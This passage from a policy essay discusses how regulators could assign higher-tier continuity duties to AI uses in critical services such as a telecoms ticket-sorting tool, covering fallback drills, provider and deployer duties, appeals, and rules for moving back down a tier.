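The EU's financial registers already work in a similar way. British regulators expect critical suppliers to identify the essential parts of their supply chain and update their maps of it at least yearly (Bank of England, 2024, SS6/24). Vendors can change models more often than that. Some missing reports do more harm than others. If a vendor with 10 of the 30 operators fails to report, the regulator still sees a group of 20, but if the blood service had bought its model through that vendor, nobody would connect it to the group.

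### Where else the rule errs

A short drill can miss a backlog that builds slowly. With 19 clerks, the operator would pass a one-day test because the queue would still be short. But each day 100 more tickets would arrive than the clerks could sort, so by the end of a ten-day outage about 1,000 would be waiting, which is more than 12 hours' work. The regulator therefore has to specify how long an outage the drill represents, or at least calculate what would happen if the outage continued.

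An organisation can also make a drill too easy, for example by choosing a quiet Sunday, warning everybody in advance and inviting two retired clerks back for the day. Surprise drills would help, and so would using tickets from the worst storm of the previous year.

The limit is a judgement, and a small difference can change the result. A use stays in the low tier if restoration takes 3 hours 50 minutes but moves up if it takes 4 hours 10 minutes, although callers would hardly notice the difference. After three years, the ticket tool is far enough over the limit that this does not matter, but other cases will be close.

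### Duties that fit the reason for moving up

A higher tier is useful only if its duties address the problem that led to the reclassification. An operator with no clerks and an operator that can't detect a bad update both fail step two, but a fallback drill would do little for the second operator.

| Why the use moved up | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty | Regulator's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the work by hand | Tell customers how long an outage might last | Keep a continuity plan and hold fallback drills | Set the tolerable interruption and check the drills |
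| Moving to another product is slow | Give exit support, including data in a usable format | Choose a substitute and test it | Check that rivals have spare capacity |
| An update could cause unnoticed errors | Give notice of model changes and offer a fixed version | Test the system against known answers | Decide when an old version is too unsafe to keep |
| Many organisations share one model | Report incidents to all of them | Report which product does the job | Combine the reports and hold a joint drill |

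Most of the provider's duties have a precedent in SS6/24. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators require critical suppliers to test changes before making them, and expect them to warn customers and plan how to respond if a change goes wrong, for instance by reversing it. Suppliers must also set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and tell their customers what it is. If a service ends for any reason, including insolvency or a political decision, the supplier must help customers move and must return their data. It doesn't have to share more of its technology than an orderly transfer needs.

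Notice should last at least as long as customers need to restore their work. The two weeks' notice that OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-4o would be long enough for the ticket operator but far too short for the Pentagon, which took seven months to remove Claude.

Unchanging versions of a model, like the dated ones that many providers already offer, cost money to keep running, and an old version may have a security flaw that the new one no longer has. A promise to keep an old version available therefore needs an end date and an exception for serious flaws.

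Deployers can prepare for a switch by naming a substitute in advance. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the next-best model from a different provider for each task and treating the gap between the two models' scores as the performance lost by switching. The gap helps a bank pick a substitute but doesn't measure how long the move would take, since the substitute would first need separate security, legal and risk reviews. A substitute from another provider may also make the same mistakes as the first model.

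The regulator's duties are the most likely to be forgotten. Contracts often divide responsibility for a cloud service between the supplier and one customer. The Bank of England points out that this division was never meant to deal with risks to the whole system, since neither side considers what happens when many customers fail together. Its example of a shared weakness is an AI model that many firms use and that stops working as intended. Only someone who receives reports from all the firms can tell them they share the problem.

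New duties also need a starting date. British critical suppliers have 12 months from designation to map their services, write an incident plan and run their first tests. A year seems reasonable for an AI provider that has never had to do these things. The operator can start much sooner, because it needs no new technology to find out how many tickets its clerks can sort.

### Why dangerous capabilities need different duties

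Companies and governments mostly respond to dangerous capabilities by limiting access. They tighten security, refuse some requests and delay or stop a release. Research on the subject has a similar focus. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts, and their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, concentrates on catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. Keeping a model available to a telecoms operator would not address any of these risks.

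The two sets of duties can conflict. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew access to two of its most powerful models after the Trump administration issued a directive on national security grounds (The Irish Times, *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showed the danger of relying too much on a few models, and he compared that danger to the systemic risks of 2008 (Stan, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, 2026).

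A fast shutdown guards against the harm a model could do, but it is also the failure that the model's dependents need protection from. A notice period can't resolve this conflict, because a government that believes a model is dangerous will not wait ten days for an operator to check a replacement. If the deployer has its own fallback, its dependents are protected without keeping the model running, and the government can more easily order a shutdown. For critical infrastructure, *SoK* recommends both limiting what AI may do on its own and holding exercises in running services without it.

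### Contesting a higher tier

The operator should be able to challenge the result before the full duties apply. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) offers a usable model. A supplier usually has three months to respond in writing and can choose to supply extra data. The Treasury must also consult the financial regulators and may consult others. For the ticket tool, the emergency call service would be an obvious body to consult.

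The operator might show that the regulator miscounted its dependents or overlooked a working fallback. It might also accept the figures and argue that an outage is too unlikely to justify the cost. In the earlier example, the higher tier was worth its cost at a 2 per cent yearly chance of an outage but not at 1 per cent. An operator with good evidence for the lower figure should win, even if its restoration time is 60 times the limit.

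The operator should not be allowed to reduce the fallback while the reclassification is pending. This temporary ban would cost little over three months and would stop the operator from dismissing the last 3 clerks while it contests the change.

### Moving back down

With a single limit, a borderline case could keep changing tiers. Suppose an operator restores its work in 3.8 hours in one drill, then in 4.3, 3.9 and 4.2 hours in the next three. The case would move up a tier, then down, then up again, perhaps only because one clerk was ill. Providers would have to change contracts each time.

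A lower limit for leaving the tier than for entering it would keep a use from moving back and forth. A use might move up when restoring the work takes more than 4 hours, and move down only after two drills at least six months apart have each taken no more than 2 hours. The operator in the example would move up once and stay there until it had clearly improved. The EU's rules for online platforms have a similar effect, because a service must stay below the user threshold for a full year before it loses its designation. HM Treasury can also remove a supplier's designation, normally on the regulators' advice and sometimes more quickly than it designated the supplier. Its published process has no numerical limit for removal, so the 2-hour figure is illustrative.

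The ticket operator could return to the low tier by rehiring all 17 clerks for €680,000 a year, but it may not need to. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 daily tickets concern emergency lines. A simple filter that puts these tickets first, like the one that could guard against shared errors, would also help in an outage if it ran separately from the AI tool and had its own list of the lines. The clerks would then get an average of 2.5 urgent tickets an hour, and 3 clerks can sort 12.5. In a drill, they start within an hour and no urgent ticket waits longer than 90 minutes.

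In a real outage, 1,700 tickets a day would still go unsorted, but none of them should be about a line that somebody needs to call an ambulance. Customers with slow broadband would wait longer for help that week, and the operator would have to decide whether to add clerks to prevent that. The filter would miss a ticket that gave the wrong line number, or one about a damaged cable that carried emergency calls along with other traffic. Running last year's tickets through the filter would show how often it misses such tickets.

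The operator must keep holding drills after it leaves the higher tier. If the duty ended there, the list of emergency lines could go out of date and the last clerks could leave, and nobody would know until the tool failed. The yearly drill therefore applies to every use that passes step one, whichever tier it is in.
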